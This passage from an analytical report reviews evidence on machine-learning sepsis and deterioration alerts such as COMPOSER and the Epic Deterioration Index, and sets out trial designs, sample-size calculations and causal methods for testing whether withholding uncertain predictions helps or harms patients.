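Boussina and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of TREWS, another machine-learning sepsis alert. Patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays. The study was not randomised, and clinicians may confirm alerts more readily when sepsis is obvious or when they have time, either of which could improve outcomes by itself.

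Two small randomised trials also reported benefits. One tested a machine-learning sepsis alert in 142 patients and found fewer deaths and shorter stays. A trial with about 71 patients per group and the mortality seen in San Diego would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the alert prevented nearly every death. A positive result from a trial this small is therefore likely to overstate the effect. The other trial, at a single centre, tested Epic's sepsis score and found that patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days.

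*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, has the strongest design of the larger studies. It followed 9,938 patients on four general medical units of one academic hospital. It used a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients should be nearly alike, except that only those above the threshold trigger an alert. At the threshold, the alert lowered the risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

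That estimate applies only to patients at the threshold, as HealthITAnalytics' *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk* notes. This is an advantage here, because the decision to alert is closest for these patients. The alert prompted the nurse and physician to assess the patient together, which is much like a deferral, and did not order any treatment. The study is therefore better evidence for sending borderline patients to a clinician than anything from the COMPOSER deployment, and it counts against a rule that drops them without notifying anyone.

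Hakimzada, a physician who reviewed the study for The Hospitalist, cautions that mortality did not fall, that the researchers did not test the model separately from the workflow, and that the study took place at one hospital. The main outcome also included rapid response calls, which a joint bedside assessment might replace without changing the patient's course.

*RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*, in Healthcare Innovation, reports that in a larger study of the same index, mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. If the score decided who was high-risk, closer monitoring after the launch could have brought less sick patients into the group and lowered its mortality without preventing any deaths. HealthITAnalytics describes a model at a children's hospital, where deterioration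 events fell by 77% in the 18 months after a pilot compared with an earlier safety programme. Other things probably changed too, given how large the fall was.

None of these studies randomised abstention, deferral or a waiting rule, and the published accounts don't separately count harm from missed or delayed cases. Most of the designs would make this harm hard to detect. A study of confirmed alerts excludes patients who never triggered an alert, and a comparison at the threshold excludes patients whose scores stayed low throughout. COMPOSER's evaluation comes closest to measuring this harm, because its mortality figure includes the patients the model missed.

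### A trial that would test abstention

Schuler and colleagues note that alert systems are well suited to randomised trials, since a program can activate alerts for one group and suppress them for the other. It can also randomise which of two models triggers the alert. To test abstention, the two models would be identical except for what staff see when a prediction is uncertain:

1. The model scores every patient and records the result, including whether its rule would abstain. It does this in every group, so that researchers can identify the same kind of patient in each.
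2. At a patient's first uncertain score, the program assigns the patient at random. In one group staff see the prediction as usual. In the other the program withholds it and asks a clinician to assess the patient.
3. The assignment lasts for the whole stay. An alert at noon changes what staff measure and treat afterwards, so switching a patient between groups every hour would mix the effects.
4. Researchers count deaths, late treatments and needless treatments in everybody enrolled, whether or not they turn out to have sepsis.

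In a third group, the program would withhold the prediction and display nothing, as probably happened in San Diego. Comparing this group with the second would show whether the message to staff is worth having.

The same design would directly test a waiting rule for patients with flat risk trajectories. Patients would enter the trial once their score had stayed near the threshold for, say, 12 hours despite new measurements. The program would then assign them either to an immediate assessment or to a wait for one more named result, with a deadline.

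Randomising individual patients has one serious drawback. If abstention helps by reducing alert fatigue, it helps every patient a nurse looks after, including those in the group with all predictions shown. The two groups would then look alike even though abstention had worked. Randomising whole wards, or alternating months on the same ward, avoids this but needs more patients, because patients on one ward tend to have similar outcomes. The usual multiplier is:

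1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients in each ward or ward-month and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 patients and an ICC of 0.01, the trial needs almost exactly twice as many patients.

### How many patients it would take

For a comparison of two death rates, p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

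n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 11.4% to 9.5%, the bracketed term is 0.187 and the squared difference is 0.000361, so n is about 4,060 patients per group. The San Diego departments see about eight septic patients a day and would need almost three years to enroll both groups.

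That is the size of a trial comparing COMPOSER with no model. A trial of abstention would have to be much larger, because abstention affects far fewer people. If it changes what staff see for only 15% of septic patients, and lowers mortality among them by 1.9 points, mortality across all septic patients falls by 0.285 points. Detecting an effect diluted this much multiplies the required number of patients by 1/0.15², or about 44. After adjusting for the second death rate being closer to the first, the trial would need about 193,000 patients per group, which would take more than 130 years at San Diego's pace. The share affected may be even lower than 15%, because hiding a prediction makes no difference to a patient whose score was too low to trigger an alert.

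Enrolling only patients with uncertain predictions avoids the dilution, because abstention then affects every patient in the trial. The required sample size returns to 4,060 patients per group. Hospitals would still have to screen about 54,000 septic patients to find them. Ten health systems the size of San Diego's could do that in just under two years. If the true effect were half as large, each group would need about 17,000 patients.

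Nobody knows at randomisation which patients have sepsis. Selecting them afterwards is risky, because a displayed prediction can influence who gets cultures and antibiotics, and so who counts as septic. It is safer to analyse everyone enrolled. In the late-2023 test of COMPOSER-LLM, which included emergency patients whose score had passed 0.5, Shashikumar and colleagues recorded sepsis in 16.6%. Mortality was 8.9% among patients with sepsis, 1.5% among the rest and 2.7% overall. If sepsis deaths fell by 17% and other deaths did not change, overall mortality would fall to about 2.5%, and detecting that difference would take about 63,000 patients per group.

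| Who is in the trial | Comparison | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| All septic patients, model on or off | Deaths, 11.4% and 9.5% | 4,060 |
| All septic patients, abstention affects 15% | Deaths, 11.4% and 11.1% | 193,000 |
| Only septic patients with uncertain predictions | Deaths, 11.4% and 9.5% | 4,060 |
| Everybody with an uncertain prediction | Deaths, 2.7% and 2.5% | 63,000 |
| Patients with uncertain predictions who need treatment | Missed treatments, 31% and 42% | 300 |

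The last row uses the rates at which clinicians in the survey missed treatment without a model and with a deferral message. If deferral does as much harm in live care, a trial could detect it with about 300 patients per group who need treatment. If one patient in six is septic, that means enrolling about 1,800 per group. Physicians who don't know which group each patient was in would have to decide from the records who needed treatment, which is slow but feasible. A hospital could therefore find out fairly soon whether deferral messages delay or prevent treatment, long before anyone could measure their effect on deaths.

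### Using existing records

Schuler and colleagues accept that large trials may be too slow or costly to run for every alert system. Researchers can instead look for natural comparisons in the records of hospitals whose models already abstain or defer. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this, depending on which data the hospital has stored.

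If it has kept the model's hidden predictions, it can compare them with the clinicians' decisions on the same deferred cases. The effect of deferral is then:

effect on deferred cases = clinicians' accuracy − model's accuracy

Researchers more often report how much the whole system improves on the model alone, which is the improvement on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on those cases by about 21 percentage points, or about 4 points across all the images. The gain on deferred cases was about 26 points for male patients, and smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. In a task with photographs of galaxies, where people were less accurate than the model, deferring more than 30% of cases made the results worse.

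If the hospital has not kept the hidden predictions, it can use a regression discontinuity, as Gallo and colleagues did. The comparison is between cases just on either side of the cut-off for deferral:

effect at the cut-off = average result just above − average result just below

This method assumes that the two groups are alike in every other way. Researchers can find evidence against that assumption but can never prove it. The method also needs many cases close to the cut-off, and in the tests by Palomba and colleagues, most estimates on real data were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

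As published, both methods measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes. With the comparison at the cut-off, a hospital can compare deaths or time to antibiotics instead of accuracy. Outcomes are harder to measure with the hidden-prediction method, because the hospital sees whether a patient dies or recovers under only one of the two decisions.

COMPOSER's design would suit such a study. It rejects an hour of data when the larger of its two p-values is below 0.05. Researchers could take hours in which the underlying score was high enough for an alert and compare patients whose larger p-value was 0.04, whose alert was withheld, with patients at 0.06, whose alert appeared. They would need to recalculate the withheld scores and use only each patient's first such hour, because a rejected patient may still trigger an alert an hour later.

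UC San Diego Health (2024) reported that many of its inpatient units had also adopted COMPOSER, so the records needed for this comparison may already exist. Few patients will have a score that high and fall so close to the cut-off, but there would probably be enough to detect a delay of several hours in giving antibiotics, though not a difference of one or two percentage points in the death rate.
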